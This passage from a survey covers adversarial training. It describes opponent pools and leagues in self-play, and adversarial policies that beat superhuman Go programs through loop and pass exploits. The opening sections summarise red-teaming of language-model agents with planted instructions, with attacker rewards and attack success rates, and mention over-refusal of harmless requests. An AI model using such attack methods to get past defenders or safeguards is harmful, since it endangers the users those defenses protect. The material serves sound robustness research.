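*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also saves past defenders for the attacker to practice against. When it trains tool-using agents, 40% of the games with planted instructions pair the current attacker with the current defender. Another 25% pair the current defender with an old attacker, 25% pair the current attacker with an old defender, and 10% use fixed attacks. The pools of old attackers and old defenders each hold up to four versions, and versions with higher average rewards are more likely to be included.

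They compared four arrangements, with one training run each. Every row uses the same untrained defender, so the last column compares the attackers' strength.

| Pool of past opponents | Attack success against the trained defender | Tasks completed safely | Trained attacker's success against the untrained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Old attackers only | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
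| Old defenders only | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

The pools did better in every comparison, but the defender gained only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance with a single run per row. The attacker gained more, mainly from practice against old defenders. Although one run isn't enough to settle it, this goes against the reasoning behind ARLAS, in which the attacker never trains against an old defender.

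The saved attackers were far more useful as a source of difficult examples after co-training than as opponents during it. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two stronger models, kept the examples in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate them. Attack success fell to 0.25%, compared with 9.0% when the defender imitated the same two models on the same amount of data from fixed attacks. This step requires stronger models to imitate, which developers of the most capable models may not have.

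### Replaying attacks instead of attackers

A saved attacker can write new attacks to fit a new task, but it is a complete model that has to be stored and run. Saving only the attacks takes less storage and compute. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) does this for web agents and reruns the saved attacks to check whether they still work on the current defender.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, which replays the failures of both attacker and defender. One model plays both roles, and a judge scores each reply from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker earns (score − 1)/4 and the defender earns (5 − score)/4, so the two rewards add to 1. If the attacker earns less than 0.5, the program stores the harmful goal for another try, and if the defender earns less than 0.5, it stores the attack.

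The program replays the items with the highest priority:

priority = (1 − *r*) + √2 · √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r* is the latest reward on the item, *n* is how often the program has replayed it, and *N* is the number of items in the pool. The first term favors failures and the second favors items with few replays. When the reward on an item reaches the threshold, the program removes that item from the pool.

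The second term dominates at first. The judge gives whole-number scores, so the reward on a stored item is either 0 or 0.25, and the first term varies by only 0.25. Each pool settled at about 80 items. At that size, the second term falls from 2.96 for an item with no replays to 2.09 after one and 1.71 after two. The program therefore mostly replays the items in turn, and it favors the worst failures only among items it has already replayed at least twice.

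The ablation compared the full method with versions that drew from the pool at random or had no replay. Averaging the published attack success rates over six attack methods gives:

| Model | No defense | Self-play without replay | Random replay | Prioritized replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

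Self-play alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding replay cut the remaining attack success by more than half on two models and by about a fifth on Mistral. A fourth model, Vicuna-7B, shows the same ordering, but the paper gives two figures for one of its attacks, 5.1% and 10.1%. All training goals were harmful, so the model could also have improved its score by refusing more. The Qwen version refused 25.3% of harmless requests on a test of excessive caution, a lower rate than with four other defenses, but the paper gives no figure for the undefended model.

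Wang and colleagues also present reward curves as evidence that replay stops a cycle of forgetting. Without the pool, the two sides' rewards mirror each other and swing around 0.5, whereas both trend upward with it. But the two rewards add up to 1 in every exchange, so they can't both rise on average over the same exchanges. The curves with replay must combine different sets of exchanges for the two roles, such as old goals for the attacker and old attacks for the defender. Rising rewards on these would show progress on past failures. However, two steadily improving opponents would also produce the mirrored swings around 0.5 seen without replay.

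Removing solved items weakens the protection against forgetting. The program deletes a stored attack once the defender gives one good enough reply, so an attack that works half the time could disappear after a single lucky refusal. If the defender later forgets how to resist it, the loss will show up in training only if the attacker finds the same attack again. Keeping a small sample of solved attacks in the pool would fix this with little extra computation.

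## Leagues that include specialist opponents

A pool of past opponents contains only strategies that training has already produced. If none of them exploits a particular weakness, practice against the pool won't expose it. A league adds agents called exploiters to find such weaknesses. They train to beat particular opponents and don't have to play well against anyone else.

Self-play can miss a weakness in an agent's strategy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game in which players build and command armies. An agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more games, so training pushes it back to ground units. Its past versions never learned to use aircraft either, so no opponent in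 its pool would exploit a poor air defense.

### AlphaStar's three kinds of agent

The AlphaStar league had 12 learning agents, four for each of StarCraft's three races, which have different units and buildings. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were the players DeepMind wanted to produce. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. All 12 began as networks trained to imitate people's play in 971,000 recorded games.

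During training, the program regularly saved frozen copies of the agents, which stayed in the league as opponents:

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, plus their past versions when it is losing badly | All saved players |
| **When the program saves a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | When it wins over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | When it wins over 70% of games against every saved player, or after 2 billion steps |
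| **Reset to the imitation network** | Never | After every save | After a save, with 25% probability |

Main agents chose saved players as opponents using PFSP, which favored those that were hard to beat. This weighting matters more in a league than in an ordinary pool, because a successful exploiter may be a single player among hundreds. Suppose a main agent beats 899 saved players 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. If it chose opponents uniformly, it would meet the exploiter in an average of one in 900 games. With the weight (1 − *x*)², where *x* is its win rate against each opponent, it would meet the exploiter in about 26% of games.

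Resetting exploiters to human-like play keeps them varied, because an exploiter that could otherwise keep using the same weakness may find a new one. At AlphaStar's speed of about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, a main exploiter trained for at most about 22 hours before it was reset.

A new exploiter may be too weak to win any games, which would leave it with no learning signal. If a main exploiter won less than 20% of its games against the current main agent, it played half of its games against past main agents. These were weighted by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the exploiter's chance of winning, to favor opponents near its own level. The exploiter could then improve gradually until it could beat the current main agents.

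After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 saved players. The final main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players in online games. The agents played under anonymous accounts, so their opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues note that these ratings don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agents in repeated games.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

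The ablations used smaller runs of 10 billion steps, with one race on one map. The first set had only main agents and varied how their opponents were chosen. An Elo rating measured average strength against a fixed set of test agents. The lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, measured forgetting.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
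|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equal shares | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play finished only 21 Elo points behind the best method, which means the best method would win barely more than half of the games between them. But the agent trained by ordinary self-play typically lost more often than not to at least one of its past versions. Agents trained only against past versions forgot much less but were far weaker on average. Training against a mix of current and past versions gave the highest Elo and the least forgetting.

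The second set of ablations added exploiters to the mixed method:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters also added | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two leagues. Each league plays a mixture of its members, chosen at the Nash equilibrium, and the score is the expected result. A league of strong players can still score badly if they all share a weakness that the other league can exploit.

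Both kinds of exploiter made the main agents stronger. The 284-point Elo gap between the first and last rows implies that the main agents from the full league would win roughly 70% of games against those trained without exploiters. However, the test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may have favored agents that had practiced against similar opponents. The rise in relative population performance doesn't show how much harder the main agents became to exploit, because a league with exploiters can field the exploiters themselves.

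In the full run, main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as evidence that the main agents had become more robust. But every main exploiter started from the same imitation network and had less than a day to train, while the main agents kept everything they had learned. The exploiters may have run out of time to find the remaining weaknesses.

The match records are better evidence that the main agents were not cycling. Among players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The exploiters kept countering one another, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

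The league depended on human games throughout training. In the ablations, an agent trained without them reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer player. An agent trained only to imitate human play reached 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points. Adding a penalty for departing from human-like play raised the rating to 1,400, and adding rewards for following strategies taken from human games raised it to 1,540. A league in a field without such data would need another source of competent and varied play.

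### A general recipe for growing a population

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a general scheme called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any training method that produces a good reply to a given mixture of opponents. The scheme works like this:

1. Start with one policy for each side, such as random play.
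2. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture for each side, which gives every stored policy a probability.
4. For each side, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing payoffs and return to step 3.

The rule in step 3 determines the training method. If it puts all the probability on the newest stored policy, training responds only to the latest opponent. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, and the probabilities from a Nash equilibrium of the table give an older method called double oracle.

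Rock-paper-scissors shows how double oracle works. If both sides start with rock, the best response is paper. In a table containing rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture. Double oracle finds the exact equilibrium in three rounds, whereas fictitious play only approaches it. But double oracle had to add every move in the game to the table first, and in the worst case it must also do so in much larger games.

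An equilibrium mixture can also leave out useful opponents. In the second round above, rock had zero probability, so a new policy would not have trained against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability. AlphaStar changed the scheme further by giving each role its own mixture and letting main agents keep learning instead of training a new policy each round.

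Lanctot and colleagues also measured how badly agents can overfit to the opponents they train with. Pairs of agents learned a game of laser tag together. When each agent then played with partners from other runs of the same training, the pair's combined score fell by 34% on a small map and 72% on a larger one. With a parallel version of PSRO, the losses were only 5.5% and 15%. In a game about collecting apples, where the agents hardly needed to respond to each other, scores barely fell even without PSRO.

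In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, PSRO at first approached the equilibrium faster than neural fictitious self-play, Heinrich and Silver's earlier method of imitating an agent's own past behavior. Neural fictitious self-play eventually became harder to exploit, but PSRO won more against fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that averaging behavior at each decision is more precise than choosing among whole policies at the start of a game.

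Estimating the payoff table takes up much of the computation. With *K* policies on each side, the table has *K*² entries, and each entry takes many games to estimate. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version avoids the full table by adjusting the mixtures as it plays games, but loses some accuracy. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation the scheme needs, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

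### Why middling skill needs the most variety

The number of different opponents a population needs may depend on how strong its members are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest around the middle and narrow at both ends.

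Czarnecki and colleagues start from two premises about games that people enjoy. Practice improves results, so stronger players generally beat weaker ones, and there are many styles of play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. They propose that style matters less near the top, where skill decides most games. At the bottom, few strategies lose to everything else.

A simplified game shows why the width matters for training. Suppose strategies form layers, each strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. If one layer contains rock, paper and scissors, an agent that trains only against rock can win by switching to paper, which is in the same layer. If the population contains all three, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat every member. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that agents keep improving if the population is large enough to cover the relevant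 layer and each new agent must beat every member of the population.

Real games don't have such neat layers, so the paper replaces them with Nash clusters. The first cluster contains the strategies used in the game's equilibrium. Removing these and finding the equilibrium of the remaining strategies gives the second cluster, and so on. The size of a cluster shows how many styles coexist at that level.

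Another theorem shows that very long cycles exist. Two players could use their opening moves to identify themselves, look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. If each can send *n* bits of information before the result is settled, then any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies is possible, including one long cycle. For Go, *n* is at least 1,000. But nobody trying to win would play these strategies, and the theorem doesn't show that the whole game is shaped like a top.

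To test for this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 2,000 programs for each of eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. The programs searched to different depths and made different random choices, and some tried to lose. After removing duplicates, the researchers found the largest Nash clusters among programs of medium strength. They found a similar shape among AlphaStar's saved players.

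They then simulated training by starting with the weakest programs and repeatedly replacing the oldest member of the population with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. In one purely cyclic artificial game, no population was large enough, while in an artificial game with no cycles, a population of one was enough. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields, stronger play required more variety.

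These tests depend on which strategies the researchers sampled. The StarCraft data are especially hard to interpret, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, because AlphaStar trained later agents to beat earlier ones. This training method alone could put the earliest agents at the narrow bottom of the spinning top.

Later studies of human games avoid this problem. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games from two online chess sites. The clusters it measured were never much larger than 50, so a population of 50 covered them well. *JiangJun* (2023) also found this shape in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

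If the account is right, a good warm start also reduces the number of opponents needed, because training starts above the widest part. Whether this applies to red-teaming is less clear, because the theorems assume zero-sum games, which many red-teaming games are not, and nobody has shown that stronger attackers and defenders need less variety in their opponents. Red-teaming games could resemble Blotto instead.

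### A league on a smaller budget

AlphaStar used 32 specialized processors for each of its 12 agents. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's methods at Tencent with 144 graphics processors. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and trained on them at about 1/30. They also simplified the task to one race on one map.

Their first league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, following AlphaStar's design. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. Training the exploiters for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days each time. With fewer steps, they were too weak to catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as it improved, so they gave it little useful opposition.

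Han and colleagues made two changes to the exploiters. First, they fine-tuned the imitation network on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from the resulting networks. Second, at the end of a training period, the program continued from a past exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. It chose the one closest to 50%, or reset the exploiter if none qualified. The main agent then faced opponents close to its own level that didn't all rely on the same strategy.

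The main agent also received two kinds of help unrelated to exploiters. Hand-written rules gave it some basic responses, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days of training, a penalty kept its play close to that of a recent version of itself.

In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters alone produced clearly stronger main agents than the AlphaStar-style league did, but the relative population performance of the whole league rose only slightly. The rules added a little and the penalty much more, so the exploiters account for only part of the final result.

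After 57 days, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Its 24 wins against the two Master-level players are weaker evidence of its skill, because those players specialized in races other than the one they played in these games. It won 11 of 12 games against two players at the higher Grandmaster level who did specialize in that race. At the end of training, the main agent beat each of the league's 583 agents more often than not, except for a few of the most recent exploiters, which could still find weaknesses for it to fix. By contrast, Han and colleagues observe that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with its main agents, and argue that the computing power used to train them should have gone elsewhere.

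Measuring a league also takes many games. Han and colleagues took half of their saved agents and played 100 games between every pair, for a total of about 4 million games. All of training took 25.7 million.

### Variety without exploiters

A league can also draw unfamiliar opponents from a fixed collection. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race in groups of four. They drew 75% of opponents from the learner's own past versions, favoring recent ones, and 25% from a fixed pool of 20 other policies. Four of the 20 had learned to fly as fast as possible without seeing their opponents, and the other 16 came from agents that had trained together in one group. None of the 20 had trained against the learner, so they were not exploiters. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

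In 64,000 simulated races against mixed opponents, the league policy completed more of its races than any other method. Its average lap took 4.96 seconds, compared with 5.06 for a policy trained only against its own past versions and 4.93 for one trained alone. The policies trained alone won the most races, but they crashed far more often. The test opponents included the same kinds of policy as the training pool, which probably helped the league policy.

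Races between copies of the same policy avoid this advantage. With four drones, the league policy and the one trained only against its past versions both completed about 90% of the race on average. The league policy did better in larger groups, though its completion rate fell to 56% with eight drones. Agents that had trained together had adapted to their particular partners, as the laser-tag players had. They almost never crashed into one another, but when one of them raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%.

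The league policy also raced real drones against a five-time Swiss champion. It finished all five one-on-one races, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average. However, a motion-capture system gave the policy the positions and speeds of all the drones, while the champion had only the view from an onboard camera.

Developers of a language-model defender could build a similar pool from attackers trained separately with different methods or rewards. This would take much less compute than training exploiters throughout the run, but attackers in a fixed pool can't learn to find new weaknesses that appear as the defender changes.

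## Strong agents that lose to weak but unusual play

Exploiters are worth adding to a league only if strong agents have weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss. Experiments with simulated robots and Go programs show that such weaknesses exist and can be severe. Researchers trained adversarial policies, which are agents that learn to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. An adversarial policy often wins by odd play that would lose to almost any other opponent.

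### Beating almost everyone is not the same as being unbeatable

A policy's exploitability is how much its worst possible opponent can gain over the value of the game:

exploitability of π = (highest average payoff any opponent can get against π) − *v*

Here *v* is the opponent's payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the players take turns going first, then *v* = ½ and exploitability lies between 0 and ½.

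A player can have a high average win rate and still be easy to exploit. Imagine 1,000 rock-paper-scissors players, of whom 999 always play scissors and one always plays paper. Someone who always plays rock beats 99.9% of them but is maximally exploitable, because paper wins every time. Someone who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, but only breaks even on average against each of the 1,000.

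Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead find a lower limit by training an attacker, as McDonald and colleagues did for their fighting game. If the attacker wins 97% of games, for example, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long, and could observe the victims' actions but not the inside of their networks. The victims never changed, so each attacker could treat its victim as part of the environment and train with ordinary reinforcement learning.

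In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the floor in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it in the runner's observations with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They left everything else unchanged.

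| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

Blinding the runner hurt its performance against the original blocker, as expected, but made it almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The runner had therefore lost to the adversarial blocker because observing the blocker's posture made it move badly, not because the blocker was physically in the way.

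The attacker won by finding a particular kind of strange behavior that the runner couldn't cope with. The runner could cope with most other kinds, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in some penalty shootouts.

The method had limits. A sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won. The attacker did much worse when the robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that attackers are more dangerous when they control more of what the victim observes. They controlled 24 of the observed numbers with two-legged robots and 15 with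 four-legged ones. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of controlling more observations.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the original blocker. Training against both reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. They won by a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining had apparently stopped the runner from being confused.

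Self-play had not reached an equilibrium, because at an equilibrium no blocker could have improved on the original blocker's 47%. But these robots were clumsy by human standards, and more skill might have removed the weakness. Go programs are far better than any human player, so they can be used to test this.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

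KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the attacks, learned by self-play. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Their training method was much like KataGo's own, but the attacker played against the victim instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. The attacker's search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, since it would otherwise have planned for an opponent that played as it did. The attacker could run the victim's network on any position but couldn't read the numbers inside it.

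The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues avoided this disengagement by training it against increasingly strong victims. The attacker first played a network from early in KataGo's training and moved to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. They then gradually increased how much the victim searched. The attacker's network also learned to predict things like which player would own each point, so it learned something about Go even from games it lost.

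### A win by passing

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker trained for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It secured one corner of the board and scattered a few stones across the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points.

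The result depended on the scoring rules. Human players normally agree that such stray stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily that way. The Tromp-Taylor rules suit computers because they need no such agreement, but they leave every stone on the board. An empty area then counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so a few stray stones can keep a large territory from counting.

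Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules and was using them in the test games, so passing was a mistake, though one can object that the attack exploits a technicality and shows nothing about KataGo's skill at Go. The mistake was easy to fix. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a further move could still change the outcome, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

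### A win by surrounding a loop

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This one took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training by their estimate. It found a weakness that had nothing to do with passing, and it also beat KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
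| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, follows one game move by move. At move 74, the attacker begins using stones that had seemed dead to build an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, the attacker leads KataGo to form a group that connects to itself in a loop, and gradually surrounds that group. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the group and win by a huge margin with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it loses the whole group. In most such games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

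The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat this as the distinguishing feature of an adversarial policy, since an attacker that won by being better at Go would beat the amateurs too.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against programs this strong.

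People can adapt the attack better than the attacking program can. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the attacker's games. According to the project's *Human games* page, Pelrine, playing without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, and Leela Zero in 6 of 9. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

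David Wu, the creator of KataGo, recalls in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people first noticed the problem with looping groups in about 2020 or 2021, and that other programs had it too. But such groups are rare in ordinary games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attacker learned to produce these groups reliably.

### Three defenses and the attackers that beat them

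In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the looping attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later networks, along with two other defenses. The table gives results for attackers trained against each defended program. The last column is the attacker's total compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, divided by the victim's total compute.

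| Defense | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions (December 2023 network) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Looping attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Looping attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Constructed positions (May 2024 network) | Looping attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Looping attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
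| | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Looping attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Adapting an existing attacker took even less compute than the table shows. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only about 290 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. Its games tended to have larger, oblong loops.

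The gift attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

**Repeated rounds.** In each of nine rounds, the victim trained until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved victim. With at least 16 visits, the victims usually beat the attacker they had trained against and all earlier ones, and attackers generally beat earlier victims. By these measures, the two sides were not cycling or forgetting.

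The final victim was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues took a version of the original attacker from before it had discovered loops and trained it against this victim. It learned a looping attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series remained effective with far more search. The defense also made the victim weaker in ordinary play. The original, undefended KataGo network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each.

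KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Such a network might misjudge a large loop of stones because no small neighborhood shows that the group is a loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but it lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker even with 65,536.

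The 467% in the table is high because this transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training and most of the attacker's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the transformer's total. Attacks are most revealing when they use much less compute than the victim, since an attacker with equal compute could train an equally good player and win half the games through normal play. This adaptation still took a lot of compute, but the attacker won with loops rather than good Go, and a human expert could reproduce the attack.

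Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on compute. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do substantially better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur can counter all these attacks almost every time.

### Where Go stands in 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions that already contained loops and played each position 30 times against the original attacker. The mixed network lost 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. But the attacker never trained against either network, so the result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against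 an attacker trained to beat it.

KataGo began switching its self-play to transformers in late August 2026, after the first official release to support them on July 29, according to its training site. A transformer now has the highest rating of any network in the main run. That rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions that training to fix known blind spots continued through 2025, and notes that neural networks in Go are still relatively weak at very large groups and races to capture. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the 2026 transformers. They are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat, so that result doesn't settle whether they are vulnerable, and neither do their ratings.

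### How self-play can leave a gap

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, mainly because they had ruled out convolutional networks as the cause. The argument has four steps:

1. A self-play program learns from the positions that its own games reach.
2. Both sides use the same network, so they misjudge the same positions.
3. Neither side earns a reward for moving toward such a position unless it also knows how to exploit the mistake.
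4. The mistake can therefore survive while the program's win rate against other opponents keeps rising.

Wu's explanation supports the first step. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the three defenses, he writes that looping groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them well. The gift attack fits the same pattern because the rule against repetition almost never affects which move is best. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule.

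But rarity is only part of the explanation. Human beginners also see few loops, yet they can learn to handle them from a brief explanation, while KataGo needed many examples and still failed on new variations. Wu points out that loops differ in many ways, including their size, whether the stones inside are alive, and how many empty points each group has left. The network seems to learn these cases one by one rather than as a general rule.

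KataGo's own estimate of its chances is the best evidence for the second step. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, a copy playing the other side will too, so it will have no reason to attack the group. The same attack also worked against independently trained programs, which suggests that even a different self-play program might not have exposed the mistake.

The third step resembles AlphaStar's difficulty with aircraft, where early, clumsy attempts at a good strategy lost games. The looping attack takes over 100 moves and gives up much of the board, so it loses badly if the opponent answers correctly at any stage. A program that tries only part of it will usually lose and learn not to try again. The dedicated attacker could play this way because it never had to beat a competent opponent. No experiment has isolated this step, but it would explain why far more self-play had failed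 to find the attack.

Suppose that a type of position comes up in one game in 100,000, and the program loses every time. Fixing the mistake would raise its win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect. But an opponent who can bring about the position at will would win every game. A high win rate against the opponents the program meets is therefore not evidence that it would beat one that plays differently from all of them.

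Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play is not the only way to create the gap. Their two networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still lost 70.4% of games that began with loops. Human games probably contain few loops too. Self-play was supposed to add an opponent that would find the gap and supply the missing examples, but it didn't.

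### Search, network design and variety of attacks

More search nearly stops some of these attacks, but not the original one. The gift attack exploits a mistake only two or three moves deep, while looping attacks take much longer to play out, so, as Wu notes, search fixes the gift attack more easily. Even so, the gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. Increasing the search from 4,096 to 10 million visits lowered the original attacker's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from just 50 games, but even a much lower rate would mean that KataGo loses far too often to a player that amateurs can beat.

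Network design affects how often the attack works. The mixed network did better against the original attacker, which suggests that some designs evaluate loops more accurately. The vision transformer's results show that changing the design is not enough by itself, although a larger transformer with more training might do better. At 512 visits, the vision transformer also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer. This suggests that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

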